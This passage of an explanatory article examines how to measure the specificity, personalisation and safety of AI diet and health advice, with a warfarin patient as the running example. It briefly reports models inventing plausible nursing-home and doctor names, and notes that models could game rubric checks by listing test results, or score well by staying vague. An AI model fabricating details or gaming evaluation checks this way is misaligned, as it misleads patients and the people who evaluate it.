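| "Eat more vegetables." | Generic | No credit | 0.57 |
| "Eat grilled salmon." | Specific | Credit | 0.68 |
| "Replace your canned soup with two cups of lower-sodium lentil soup." | Specific | Credit | 1.00 |
| "Stir a cup of baby spinach into your soup every day." | Specific | No credit | 0.70 |
| "Because you take warfarin, keep your vitamin K intake steady." | Generic | No credit | 0.65 |
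| **Result** | **60%** | **40%** | **0.72** |

All three rules give full credit to the lentil soup, but they score the spinach differently. The Actionability Rate counts it as specific, while the gate rejects it because of the warfarin. The composite ranks it second, despite a correctness mark of zero, because validity and specificity together carry 0.70 of the weight. With a threshold of 0.5 for actionable advice, as in Drammeh's study, all five recommendations would pass, including "eat more vegetables".

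The gate is the best of the three at keeping out harmful advice, but it gives the spinach and the vegetables the same failing result. Raters should therefore record why each item failed, so that a developer knows whether the advice needs more detail, as with the vegetables, or a different food, as with the spinach.

The results also depend on what "specific" means. In the tennis example, a reply was specific if it fit that conversation and not dozens of others. By that standard, "eat grilled salmon" would fail because a chatbot could say it to almost anyone, while the advice about vitamin K would pass because it refers to Ruth's warfarin. The gate's result would still be 40%, but different advice would count toward it.

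Meena's definition therefore mixes specificity with personalisation. Wu and colleagues' definition keeps them apart, which makes their metric easier to interpret.

### When a named food is not enough

NutriOrion nearly always named a specific food, but dietitians who reviewed 30 of its plans rated their overall quality only 3.87 out of 5. Their other ratings were higher, at 4.69 for following guidelines, 4.66 for advice on components such as sodium and fibre, 4.51 for balance and 4.28 for safety.

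Wu and colleagues attribute the lower overall score to missing recipes and cooking instructions, but these may not fully explain it. The published percentages fit 59 completed reviews. The dietitians considered the plan clinically acceptable in 48 of these reviews, but would have been comfortable signing it in only 38. In 22, they noted that the plan had missed an unsafe food, which is a good reason not to sign. The dietitians reviewed no other system in this survey, so it can't show whether they would have liked generic plans even less.

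One way to measure missing detail is to list what a complete recommendation should contain. *SCORE* (2026) does this for answers about hazards. Several language-model graders check whether each claim states the hazard's type, location, timing and intensity, and whether retrieved sources support those details. The graders can mark a detail as not applicable.

A version for diet could check whether a recommendation specifies the food, amount, meal and preparation. "Eat grilled salmon" would get credit for the food and arguably the preparation, while "At lunch, heat two cups of lower-sodium lentil soup with a sliced carrot" would get credit for all four. Raters would need clear rules for when a detail can be left out, since some foods, such as an apple, need no preparation instructions. PEMAT, the checklist for patient leaflets, has the same difficulty.

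More detail can also make advice harder to follow. *Actionable Advice from Reviews via Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2026) tested models that turn customer reviews into recommendations for airlines. Extra training raised the recommendations' specificity by 10 to 20 points out of 100, but their feasibility fell from 70 to about 30 because they relied on so many tools. The study's overall score is an average of eight ratings, so a 40-point drop in feasibility lowers it by only 5 points.

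The same thing could happen with Ruth's lunch. A recipe with 15 ingredients and an hour of cooking would specify a food, an amount, a meal and a method, but someone who usually eats canned food for lunch might never make it.

### Names that match nothing

The name a model recommends can also be false. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, then looked for each name in official registers.

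In one part of the study, the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Without web search, it gave 9,081 nursing-home names, and only 5 matched a home in the right city on Medicare's register. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's commercial models, with and without web search.

| Model | Nursing homes matched | Doctors matched |
|---|---|---|
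| gpt-oss-120b, no search | 0.06% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no search | 32.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with search | 71.2% | 63.9% |

The comparison between the two models isn't exact, because gpt-oss-120b answered more versions of each question. But GPT-5.6 Terra answered the same questions with and without search, so search made a large difference.

A name without a match can still be real. The researchers required the home to be in the area's main city, so a real home in a suburb would not count. When they accepted homes anywhere in the area, GPT-5.6 Terra's results rose to 39.2% without search and 75.5% with it. Other unmatched names were assisted living brands, which this register does not cover. But many just combined the city's name with "Nursing & Rehabilitation Center", which sounds plausible almost anywhere.

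This is false specificity, meaning untrue detail that makes advice look usable. A rater who counts names would give these recommendations full marks and "Visit several well-rated homes" none, even though the named recommendations could send a family looking for a home that doesn't exist.

Looking up a doctor's name isn't always enough to expose the problem, because common names will match somebody in a big enough list. About 80% of the doctors' names from gpt-oss-120b belonged to someone in the national register, but when the researchers shuffled the first and last names at random, 69% of the new names were in the register too.

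Even the few matches in the right city seem to have been coincidences. Every question asked for a primary care doctor, but only 11.4% of the matched doctors worked in primary care, compared with 13.5% of the whole register. A useful check therefore has to cover the doctor's name, location and specialty.

Diet advice has a similar weakness. Almost any food a model mentions will be in a large food database, so a match proves little. A model is more likely to invent a brand or a number. If a chatbot recommended a particular lentil soup with 350 mg of sodium per cup, a rater would have to check that shops sell the soup and that its label gives that figure.

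This check is more important because some judges give detailed answers too much credit, a tendency called concreteness bias. An invented sodium figure could raise both the specificity score and the judge's overall score for the answer.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

When researchers use an LLM judge to label advice as specific or generic, small changes in the wording of the question can alter the result. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with replies from ordinary conversations. They had a language model write four new versions of an existing yes/no question about whether a reply was specific. Five models then judged the same replies with each version.

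The researchers measured agreement between the five versions with Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters. Kappa averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. When they repeated judgements without changing the wording, agreement was 0.89, so random variation explains little of the drop to 0.39. People who followed reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, although that figure covers several kinds of task.

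Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the original question was whether the reply was "specific to the context", while one of the new versions also required it to be "tailored". "Eat grilled salmon" is specific but not tailored to Ruth. People who compared pairs of prompts from across the study rated them 76 out of 100 on average for describing the same task, so the tasks were close but not identical.

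In a more encouraging result from the study, the original wording matched the majority verdict of the five versions 94.7% of the time on yes/no tasks in general. Kappa can still be low, because one unusual version can lower the agreement without changing the majority.

A single well-tested question may therefore be enough to find large differences between systems, but small differences are less reliable. NutriOrion's Actionability Rate was 6.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. If an LLM judge had done the labelling, a new wording could have erased that lead by changing the verdict on 7% of one system's recommendations, all in the same direction. Subasic and colleagues did not test whether rewording the specificity question changes which system comes first.

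One study found that combining the verdicts from several wordings of the judge's prompt brought judges closer to people's ratings, but five wordings cost five times as much. It suggests skipping this step for yes/no questions. A cheaper precaution is to try several wordings on a small sample and look at the recommendations whose labels change with the wording.

A prompt's definition of specificity can cause bigger problems than its phrasing. One prompt in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has the judge rate specificity by the number of names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times in a text. "Eat grilled salmon" contains none of these, so it would score close to zero. "In 2019, 40% of people in Boston wanted to eat better" would score well, even though it recommends nothing.

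The same prompt defines specific information as "concrete, verifiable, and precise" but tells the judge not to use any outside knowledge. That is reasonable for measuring writing style, but it would prevent a judge of advice from noticing that a recommended nursing home doesn't exist.

Examples can make the definition clearer. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) gave people and LLM judges sample comments on rock climbing for each level of two scales. Specificity (1 to 4) measured how precisely a comment described the climber's current movement, and actionability (1 to 3) covered what to do next. The distinction is useful for diet advice too. "Your lunch contains 1,900 mg of sodium" is specific, but it leaves out what Ruth could eat instead.

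### What to check besides the name

A metric should first measure how far the advice narrows down the choice. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that infer people's interests from the videos they watch. An interest is specific if it is distinctive enough to identify the videos it came from. Only interests that the viewing history supports count towards the score, so a model can't raise its score by inventing an unusual interest.

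For diet advice, a rater could count how many products on a supermarket shelf fit the recommendation. "A healthier soup" might fit dozens of cans, while "lentil soup with no more than 350 mg of sodium per cup" might fit three. With a count, the rater would not have to label "fish", "oily fish" and "salmon" each as either specific or generic.

The rater should then check that the named item exists, that the person can get it and that any figures are right. Next, the rater should check the amount, timing and method, where the advice needs them. These checks should be done together because rewarding amounts without verifying them would encourage models to make them up, just as asking for names can lead models to suggest nursing homes that nobody can find.

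Advice should also be only as precise as the evidence allows, and *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a method for limiting each claim in this way. The paper warns that developers could misuse the method to make a weak system look trustworthy by keeping its answers vague. It therefore recommends publishing three measures together: how well the evidence supports the claims, how much specificity remains, and how much of that specificity is supported.

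A single score would not be enough, as the example of Ruth's vitamin K shows. If a chatbot doesn't know how many leafy vegetables she usually eats, it can't tell her how much spinach would keep her intake steady. An exact amount would score higher for specificity but would be a guess. The chatbot could still ask her what she ate last week, but asking would not raise its score on a metric that counts only recommendations.

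Researchers should publish their rule for what counts as one recommendation, the exact question they gave the raters, and a separate measure of how well the raters agreed on the specificity labels. Agreement on overall quality can't replace this measure, because two dietitians may both think a plan is good but disagree about whether "oily fish" is specific.

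## How can a metric tell whether advice fits the person?

A system that recommended grilled salmon, an apple and lentil soup to all 330 patients in the NutriOrion study would have an Actionability Rate of 100%, even though none of its advice would depend on the patient. A metric has to measure personalisation as well as specificity to detect this.

Researchers have tried asking experts to score the advice, checking it against yes/no questions, and correlating patients' test results with the foods a system recommends. The most direct method is to change one fact about the patient and see whether the advice changes as it should.

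### Asking experts for a score

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) scored personalisation and actionability separately. The researchers built 12 diabetes cases, each with real readings from a wearable glucose sensor and an invented patient description. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians answered 144 patient questions about these cases. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could draw on passages from guidelines, answered the same questions. Three clinicians then rated each answer from 1 to 5, without labels showing who wrote it.

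| Quality | Chatbot | Clinicians | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 (0.75 to 0.99) |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) |

The chatbot also led on accuracy, adherence to guidelines, clarity and empathy. Its answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, but length did not explain the difference in overall quality. The source was hidden, but the raters guessed it correctly in 81% of ratings, so their opinion of chatbots could have affected the scores.

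The raters also disagreed a lot. Guo and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is near 1 when raters give each answer the same mark and near 0 when the marks depend mostly on who is rating. The ICC for a single rater was 0.22 for personalisation and 0.32 for actionability. Averaging three raters' marks raised these to 0.46 and 0.59.

Much of even this modest agreement between raters may come from the difference in scores between the chatbot and the clinicians. For overall quality, the single-rater ICC was 0.27 across all the answers, but 0.15 among the chatbot's answers and 0.05 among the clinicians'. The scores are reliable enough to compare two sources over 144 questions, but they would be a poor way to find the answers that didn't fit a patient.

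Another problem is that raters judged personalisation by explicit use of details from the case, but an answer can mention a detail even if it doesn't affect the advice. For example, "Because you take warfarin and have high blood pressure, eat a balanced diet" mentions two facts about Ruth, but the advice would suit almost anyone.

Raters also need to know who the advice is for. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the safety of answers about health and money, both with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average score for the same answers fell from about 5 to 3 out of 7 when the judge had the profile. The researchers did not formally validate the judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

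*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies the same idea to real conversations. A model collects health-related facts from a user's earlier chats, and a judge rates each new answer against them. This standard is reasonable because it includes only facts that were plausibly available to the chatbot at the time.

### Splitting the score into yes/no questions

A score from 1 to 5 leaves each rater to decide which facts about the patient matter. Metwally and McDuff (2025), in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, describe a Google method that makes those facts explicit. The researchers split broad questions into many narrow ones with yes/no answers, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics. For Ruth, "How well does this answer fit the patient?" might become:

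- Does the answer take her warfarin into account?
- Does it take her high blood pressure into account?
- Does it deal with the canned soup she eats every day?
- Does it take her sleep into account?

The full list of rubric questions was too long for human raters, so the researchers made an "adaptive" version. Gemini takes the user's question, the answer and one rubric question at a time, and labels the rubric question relevant or irrelevant. If Ruth asked about lunch, Gemini would probably drop the one about sleep.

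Three medical experts judged the same questions by majority vote, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs 77% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of kept questions that were relevant with the share of relevant questions it kept, was 0.83.

Raters agreed with each other significantly more when they answered yes/no questions than when they used 1-to-5 scales. The adaptive version kept that improvement and took about half as long as the scales, even though splitting the questions had made the original list much longer.

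One weakness is that Gemini is given the answer when it chooses the questions. If the answer never mentions warfarin, Gemini may treat the question about warfarin as irrelevant and leave it out, so the answer would lose no points for the omission. Average scores followed a similar trend whether Gemini or the experts chose the questions. This suggests that the weakness did not distort the overall results much, but one answer that missed a prescription could easily score too high without noticeably changing the average.

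### Withholding the patient's data

The researchers then tested whether each type of rubric could detect a loss of personal information. They chose 141 participants in a health study who had conditions such as diabetes, high cholesterol or severe obesity. A model answered health questions for each participant, once with the person's full data and once after the researchers had removed key test results and told the model not to use personal health data.

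An automated judge scored both answers with both types of rubric, and the researchers calculated:

Discrepancy = score with full data − score with data withheld

A rubric that detects missing health data should score answers written with the data clearly higher than answers written without it. The yes/no rubrics consistently did. The 1-to-5 scales gave smaller and inconsistent differences, so they did not reliably flag the answers written without the data. When the researchers gradually added health data to the questions in a separate test, average scores rose steadily with the yes/no rubrics but changed little with the scales.

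This is strong evidence that a broad score can miss a lack of personalisation, but the test was easy for the yes/no rubrics. The researchers changed two things at once, and a model told to ignore personal data will probably write an obviously impersonal answer. A rubric with questions about specific test results is also bound to give a lower score when those results are missing. The experiment doesn't show that patients would be better off with the higher-scoring answers.

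Tests of personalized advice also need a carefully chosen comparison. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of 12-week coaching plans. Lifestyle coaches preferred the set that used simulations of how each person's body might respond to changes in sleep and exercise, choosing it for overall quality 71.4% of the time. But the other set, labelled "generic", used each person's history from a wearable device, so the study measured what the simulations added, not the value of personal data.

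### A tree of more than 100 questions

*RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the yes/no approach. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers reviewed about 4,000 real questions from users of a health assistant. They wrote more than 100 yes/no rubrics and arranged them in a tree, with broad abilities at the top and individual checks at the bottom.

A language model works down the tree, keeping only the branches relevant to the user's question and background. Unlike Gemini in the earlier method, it chooses the checks without seeing the answer, so it can't drop a check because the answer omits that point. Its choices matched the experts' about 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may still skip rare checks that matter for safety.

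Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, and the score is:

Score = weight of the checks passed / weight of all the checks used

Equal division avoids arguments about weights but can produce odd priorities. Suppose a tree has two main branches, each worth 0.5. If one has ten checks on personal data and the other has five on communication, each personal check is worth 0.05 and each communication check 0.10. Overlooking Ruth's warfarin would then lower the score half as much as using a medical term she didn't understand.

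Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an existing method in which an LLM judge scores answers against broad principles. RubricsTree's scores agreed more closely with those of six human experts (intraclass correlation of 0.88, versus 0.29 for the existing method). Only one of the six experts was a physician.

They also tested the two methods on answers that a health assistant wrote with missing data or bad instructions. Unlike the 141-participant test, this one tested the two conditions separately. The table shows how the average score changed for questions that asked for advice or an action plan.

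| What the researchers changed | Broad judge | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Removed personal data | 14.1% higher | 12.9% lower |
| Removed important instructions | 7.3% higher | 1.1% lower |
| Added unsafe instructions | 8.0% lower | 38.2% lower |
| Replaced personal data with false values | 0.1% higher | 68.8% lower |

The first row looks a lot like passive quality. The broad judge gave better scores to advice written without the patient's data, perhaps because that advice contained fewer personal details to dispute. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how specific the answers were, so this is a guess.

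RubricsTree lowered the score in 75.3% of cases with missing data, compared with 30.0% for the broad judge, but it still missed about a quarter of them. Its judge had instructions to assume that every answer contained a dangerous omission, which may have helped it find some.

A check may require only that an answer mention a fact about the user. One sample reason for failing an answer is that it "fails to mention the user's elevated LDL-C levels" (LDL-C is a measure of cholesterol). A model could learn to pass these checks by listing every test result, and then give everyone the same diet.

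### Comparing test results with food

Wu and colleagues tried to measure personalisation in NutriOrion's plans from the recommended foods themselves, which avoids rewarding a mere mention. They paired five measurements with nutrients that patients may need to limit:

- systolic blood pressure with sodium
- blood glucose with sugar
- HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over several weeks, with sugar
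- total cholesterol with fat
- body mass index (BMI) with calories.

If the advice is personalised, patients with higher measurements should get foods with less of the matching nutrient, which produces a negative correlation. NutriOrion's strongest correlation was −0.35, between HbA1c and sugar, so HbA1c accounted for only about 12% of the variation in sugar.

The main text says NutriOrion had the strongest negative correlation on all five pairs, but the appendix shows this for only four. The exception is BMI and calories, where the ensemble (−0.34) and the Llama Self-Refine system (−0.84) had stronger negative correlations.

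The −0.84 may just reflect a small sample, as the paper doesn't report how many patients each correlation is based on. If only five patients had usable plans, the 95% confidence interval for −0.84 would run from about −0.99 to 0.16, which includes zero. A correlation of −0.35 based on all 330 patients would have a much narrower interval, roughly −0.44 to −0.25.

Wu and colleagues discount the −0.84 because the system named so few foods, but they treat the Llama chain-of-thought system's 0.81 for glucose and the ensemble's 0.78 for HbA1c as signs of unsafe advice. Both systems had even lower Actionability Rates, so the same caution should apply to their values.

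Even in a large sample, a system could produce a negative correlation without using HbA1c, by copying patients' food records. NutriOrion's plans can tell patients to "continue" eating foods they already eat, and people who know they have diabetes may already have cut down on sugar. Researchers could check for this by leaving out the "continue" foods.

The method also works only for facts that have a scale. Ruth either takes warfarin or doesn't, and if she does, the right response is to keep her vitamin K intake steady rather than minimise it.

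### Changing one fact

A swap test can check whether a prescription fits the person. The tester writes two profiles that differ in one fact, asks the same question about both and compares the advice. Before reading the answers, an expert writes down what should change and what should stay the same.

Suppose one profile describes Ruth before her doctor prescribes warfarin and the other adds the new prescription. In both, she has high blood pressure and eats canned soup for lunch. The advice to choose a lower-sodium soup should stay the same, because her blood pressure hasn't changed. The advice about leafy vegetables should change. Here are four possible pairs of answers about vegetables:

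| System | Without warfarin | With warfarin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add a cup of spinach every day | Add a carrot and keep leafy greens steady | Changes correctly |
| B | Add a cup of spinach every day | Add a cup of spinach every day | Ignores the prescription |
| C | Keep leafy greens steady because of warfarin | Keep leafy greens steady because of warfarin | Warns when there is no reason to |
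| D | Eat more vegetables | Eat more vegetables | Never adapts |

System B is right only without warfarin, and system C only with it. Each would score 50% if a grader marked the answers separately. A stricter rule gives credit only when both answers are right:

Pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

B and C then score zero because each gives the same answer for every prescription. D also fails, although a rater who saw only one of its answers might find nothing wrong with that answer.

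As a control, the tester should also run each profile several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If advice to keep leafy green intake steady appears in nine of ten answers with warfarin and one of ten without it, the prescription probably made the difference. If it appears in five of ten either way, a comparison of just one answer from each profile could still show the advice only with warfarin, by chance.

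Some facts about a person should not change the advice. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one detail to a patient's case, such as a lack of insurance or the need for an interpreter, without changing the symptoms. Any change in the model's rating of how urgently the patient needs care is a warning sign. A system that changed Ruth's whole diet whenever any detail changed would look highly personalised but fail this kind of test.

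### What published swap tests have found

Swaps are easiest to grade when the correct answer can be calculated. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg doubles the correct starting dose of heparin, another drug that slows clotting, from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, of 28 models. Its benchmark has 284 ordinary questions about drug safety and 183 "counterfactual" ones, in which altering a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, changes whether a safety rule applies. The models saw the two halves of each pair separately.

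Average accuracy was 63.6% on the ordinary questions and 45.1% on the counterfactual ones. Differences between the two sets of questions could explain some of that drop, so the results for the 89 matched pairs are more informative. On average, models got both halves right in 20.0% of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

Gemini answered 69.9% of the individual counterfactual questions correctly. If those correct answers had been spread randomly across the pairs, it would have answered both questions in a pair correctly about 49% of the time (0.699 × 0.699), which is almost exactly its actual rate. A model that consistently applied the rules it had learned should have done better.

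Models were better at adding a warning than at withdrawing one. They averaged 57.7% when the new fact made a safety rule apply and 37.1% when it meant the rule no longer applied. System C fails to withdraw warnings that no longer apply.

The models' explanations show why mentioning a fact about the patient is weak evidence of personalisation. When models wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time. In one case, a rule called for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if a measure of kidney function was below 30, but the patient's was 52. The model noted this figure and identified the correct answer, but still chose tramadol.

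These were multiple-choice questions, so no model could give a vague answer like "ask your doctor about your medicines". In open conversation a model could, and graders would have to separate wrong answers from ones too vague to judge.

Swap tests of diet advice are less developed. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) kept a nutrition plan fixed while changing the user's record from mostly Chinese dishes to mostly British ones. The recommended dishes changed and still met the nutrition goals. Another example added a seafood allergy. These examples show that the system can respond to a user's profile, but not how often it does so correctly.

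*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) gives examples of meal-plan requests with and without signs of an eating disorder. In one, the user asked for a plan of no more than 1,000 calories to help someone with binge eating disorder. The model added a caution but still wrote a plan of about 1,000 calories. Software that compared only the wording would count the caution as a change, so a grader has to compare the meals.

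The first diet test could use drugs with clear food rules, such as warfarin, because experts can agree in advance on how the advice should change. Many other facts about a person allow several good responses. If Ruth's food budget fell by half, lentils, eggs and frozen vegetables could all be sensible choices, so the expert would have to list acceptable changes instead of one right answer.

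## Is generic advice safer?

A generic recommendation is less likely to contain an error, but the person who follows it still has to choose something specific. If Ruth is told to "eat more vegetables", she may buy spinach. Whether generic advice is safer therefore depends on whether we count errors in the text or harm to the patient.

### Why detail costs accuracy

Compare two claims about Ruth's lunch. One is that some vegetable would be a good addition, and the other is that spinach would be. If the claim about spinach is true, the claim about vegetables must be true as well. The reverse doesn't hold, because carrots might suit her when spinach does not. The specific claim entails the generic one, so:

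P(specific claim is true) ≤ P(generic claim is true)

If there is a 99% chance that some vegetable would suit Ruth and an 80% chance that spinach would, naming spinach raises the risk of being wrong by 19 percentage points. Better knowledge can shrink that gap, but it can't make the specific claim more likely than the general one.

Advice is more ambiguous than a factual claim. "Eat more vegetables" can mean that some vegetable would do Ruth good, which is almost certainly true, or that any vegetable would, which is false because she takes warfarin. The inequality applies only to the first meaning. A lenient grader may have the first meaning in mind, but Ruth could easily act on the second.

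### How much detail can a model afford?

Researchers who study factual questions have turned this trade-off into scores. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, ranked the correct answers to each question from most to least detailed. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them, but a vaguer match is less informative:

Informativeness = e^(−λ × (level − 1))

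Level 1 is the most detailed answer, and λ sets how fast the credit falls as answers become less detailed. With λ at 0.7, the correct full date of birth scores 1, the right month and year 0.50, the right year alone 0.25, and a wrong answer 0.

They also had models answer each question several times and kept only what the answers had in common. For example, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for one person, all in 1958, and only the year was right. This raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

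Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, went further and set a limit on errors in advance. Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each for confidence and removes those below a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen using questions with known answers. With 99 such questions and a target of 90%, the method finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim for each question, sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. At least 90% of new answers should then contain no false claims, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. On GPT-4's short biographies, the share without errors rose from 30% to 80%, and most of the claims were kept.

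The method can always meet its target by deleting everything, because an empty answer contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often produced empty or useless answers. They proposed reporting how many answers are not empty and how many of those are fully factual.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) shows why both figures matter. Without filtering, evidence fully supported 65.3% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to a set of real search questions. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 89.1% of non-empty answers, but left only 17.2% of questions with an answer. If empty answers count as correct, the filtered system scores about 98%, even though the share of questions with a fully supported answer fell from 65% to about 15%.

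Making a claim vaguer can preserve some of the information that deleting it would lose. It is also the only way to keep an answer that consists of a single claim, as *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) points out. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replaced uncertain claims with less detailed ones. Compared with deletion, this improved a combined measure of errors and retained information by up to 36%.

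The gain can be much smaller. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* scores a supported claim as 1 if it is specific and 0.6 if it is vague, an omission as 0, and an unsupported claim as −1. Across 11,705 claims, the original answers averaged 0.846. Deleting doubtful claims raised the average to 0.902, and making some of them vaguer raised it to 0.913. Withholding whole answers scored 0.607, which was worse than leaving the errors in.

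In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose how detailed their answers should be (*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*). For each question about a date or place, they collected 20 answers from a model and taught it to give the most detailed value that at least 16 of them shared, or to say it didn't know if there was no such value. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points across four models.

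Agreement among a model's answers shows confidence, though, and a model can be confidently wrong. If a chatbot recommended spinach to Ruth 20 times out of 20, this kind of training would teach it to keep recommending spinach.

### The healthy food trap

Wu and colleagues found something similar when they checked the NutriOrion study's diet plans for conflicts with patients' drugs. They call it the "Healthy Food Trap" when models recommend foods that are good for most people but unsuitable for patients on certain drugs.

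The audit covered 157 patients, of whom 28 took warfarin, 15 took potassium-sparing diuretics (which make the body shed water but keep potassium), and 114 took statins (which lower cholesterol). The researchers compared the recommended foods with lists of foods to avoid and then checked the official drug labels. The four systems that usually named specific foods had violations in 11.5% to 16.6% of their plans.

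These averages hide large differences between drugs. The table shows the seven systems for which the researchers published a breakdown.

| System | Warfarin | Diuretics | Statins | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 28 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 114 | 11.5% |
| NutriOrion | 9 of 26 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 94 | 12.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 28 | 11 of 15 | 2 of 114 | 16.6% |
| NutriOrion without specialist roles | 16 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 114 | 16.6% |
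| Qwen, ReAct | 5 of 23 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 93 | 4.8% |
| Qwen, Self-Refine | 7 of 28 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 112 | 7.1% |
| Round table | 6 of 21 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 81 | 8.8% |

Most of the patients took statins, and their plans hardly ever broke a rule. Of NutriOrion's 38 plans for patients on diuretics or warfarin, 16 (42%) broke one. Bananas, avocados and tomatoes broke the rules for patients on diuretics because they are rich in potassium, and leafy greens broke them for patients on warfarin.

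Wu and colleagues attribute many of NutriOrion's failures to the wording of the drug labels it had to follow. A label may give only generic advice, such as avoiding foods rich in vitamin K, without listing spinach or kale. The system did not connect such warnings with specific vegetables, so it chose the wrong foods.

Some of these violations might be harmless. A list of forbidden foods doesn't distinguish a plan that continues a warfarin patient's usual spinach, which may be fine, from one that suddenly adds a daily helping.

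### Were the generic systems safe or only vague?

The Llama ReAct agent, the Llama Self-Refine system and the version of NutriOrion without its fixed workflow had no violations. Wu and colleagues call this "passive safety". They argue that the advice contains too few specifics to violate anything, and they dismiss it as clinically useless.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in this study is mixed.

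Systems that named specific foods more often had more violations, with a correlation of 0.83 across all 13 systems. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the difference between four very specific systems and nine generic ones. Among the nine generic systems, the correlation is about zero.

| System | Actionability group | Actionability Rate | Plans with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round table | Moderate | 19.5% | 8.8% |
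| Qwen, Self-Refine | Moderate | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, ReAct | Moderate | 20.8% | 4.8% |
| Ensemble | Moderate | 37.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama, chain of thought | Low | 26.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, chain of thought | Low | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama, Self-Refine | Low | 43.4% | 0% |
| NutriOrion without its fixed workflow | Low | 24.2% | 0% |
| Llama, ReAct | Low | 18.1% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues define low actionability as below 40%. By that rule, all four "moderate" systems belong in the low group, and the Llama Self-Refine system, at 43.4%, does not. The groups follow the violation rates instead, since every "moderate" system has a higher rate than every "low" one. A reader who trusts the labels will see a link between vagueness and safety that the figures for these nine systems don't support.

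The round table is the clearest counterexample. It named a specific food in only about a fifth of its recommendations, yet 8.8% of its plans had a violation. For patients on warfarin, the generic Qwen ReAct agent and the far more specific Claude had violation rates of 22% and 21%, although each figure comes from fewer than 30 plans.

Nor were the three systems with no violations silent, since they had 97, 155 and 157 plans with at least one actionable food.

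The printed numbers are also inconsistent. The main results list 32 violations in Claude's 157 plans, which would be 20.4%, but give a rate of 11.5%. The breakdown by drug lists 18 violations, which matches that rate. The same mismatch appears for GPT-4.1, the round table and both versions of NutriOrion in the breakdown. Perhaps the larger figures count every unsuitable food and the smaller ones count plans with at least one, but Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

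### Counting violations per food

A rate per plan penalises systems for naming more foods. Suppose each named food has a 2% chance of conflicting with a patient's drug. A plan that names one food has a 2% chance of a violation, while a plan that names ten has an 18% chance, even though the foods are equally well chosen. A fairer figure would be:

Violations per food = named foods that conflict with the patient's drugs / all named foods

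Wu and colleagues did not publish the number of foods each system named. If we assume that every system made the same number of recommendations per plan, we can divide the violation rate by the Actionability Rate as a rough substitute for violations per named food. This ratio is 0.12 for NutriOrion and 0.45 for the round table, so the round table's foods would be more than three times as likely to cause a violation.

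The same assumption gives a rough test of passive safety. If the Llama ReAct agent's foods were as risky as NutriOrion's, about 2 of its 97 plans should have had a violation. Having none would not be unusual, so vagueness could explain the agent's perfect record. About 8 of the Llama Self-Refine system's 155 plans should also have had a violation, but none did. Vagueness alone explains that result poorly, so the system may have chosen safer foods, or the audit may have missed some of the foods it chose.

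Even a count per food leaves out generic recommendations. To include them, a rater could list the foods a shopper would probably choose after reading the advice and check each one. If two of the ten most likely vegetables were unsuitable for Ruth, "eat more vegetables" would have a 20% risk instead of zero. "Eat more leafy greens" would have a much higher risk, although it is no more specific about what to buy.

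### When a number can do harm

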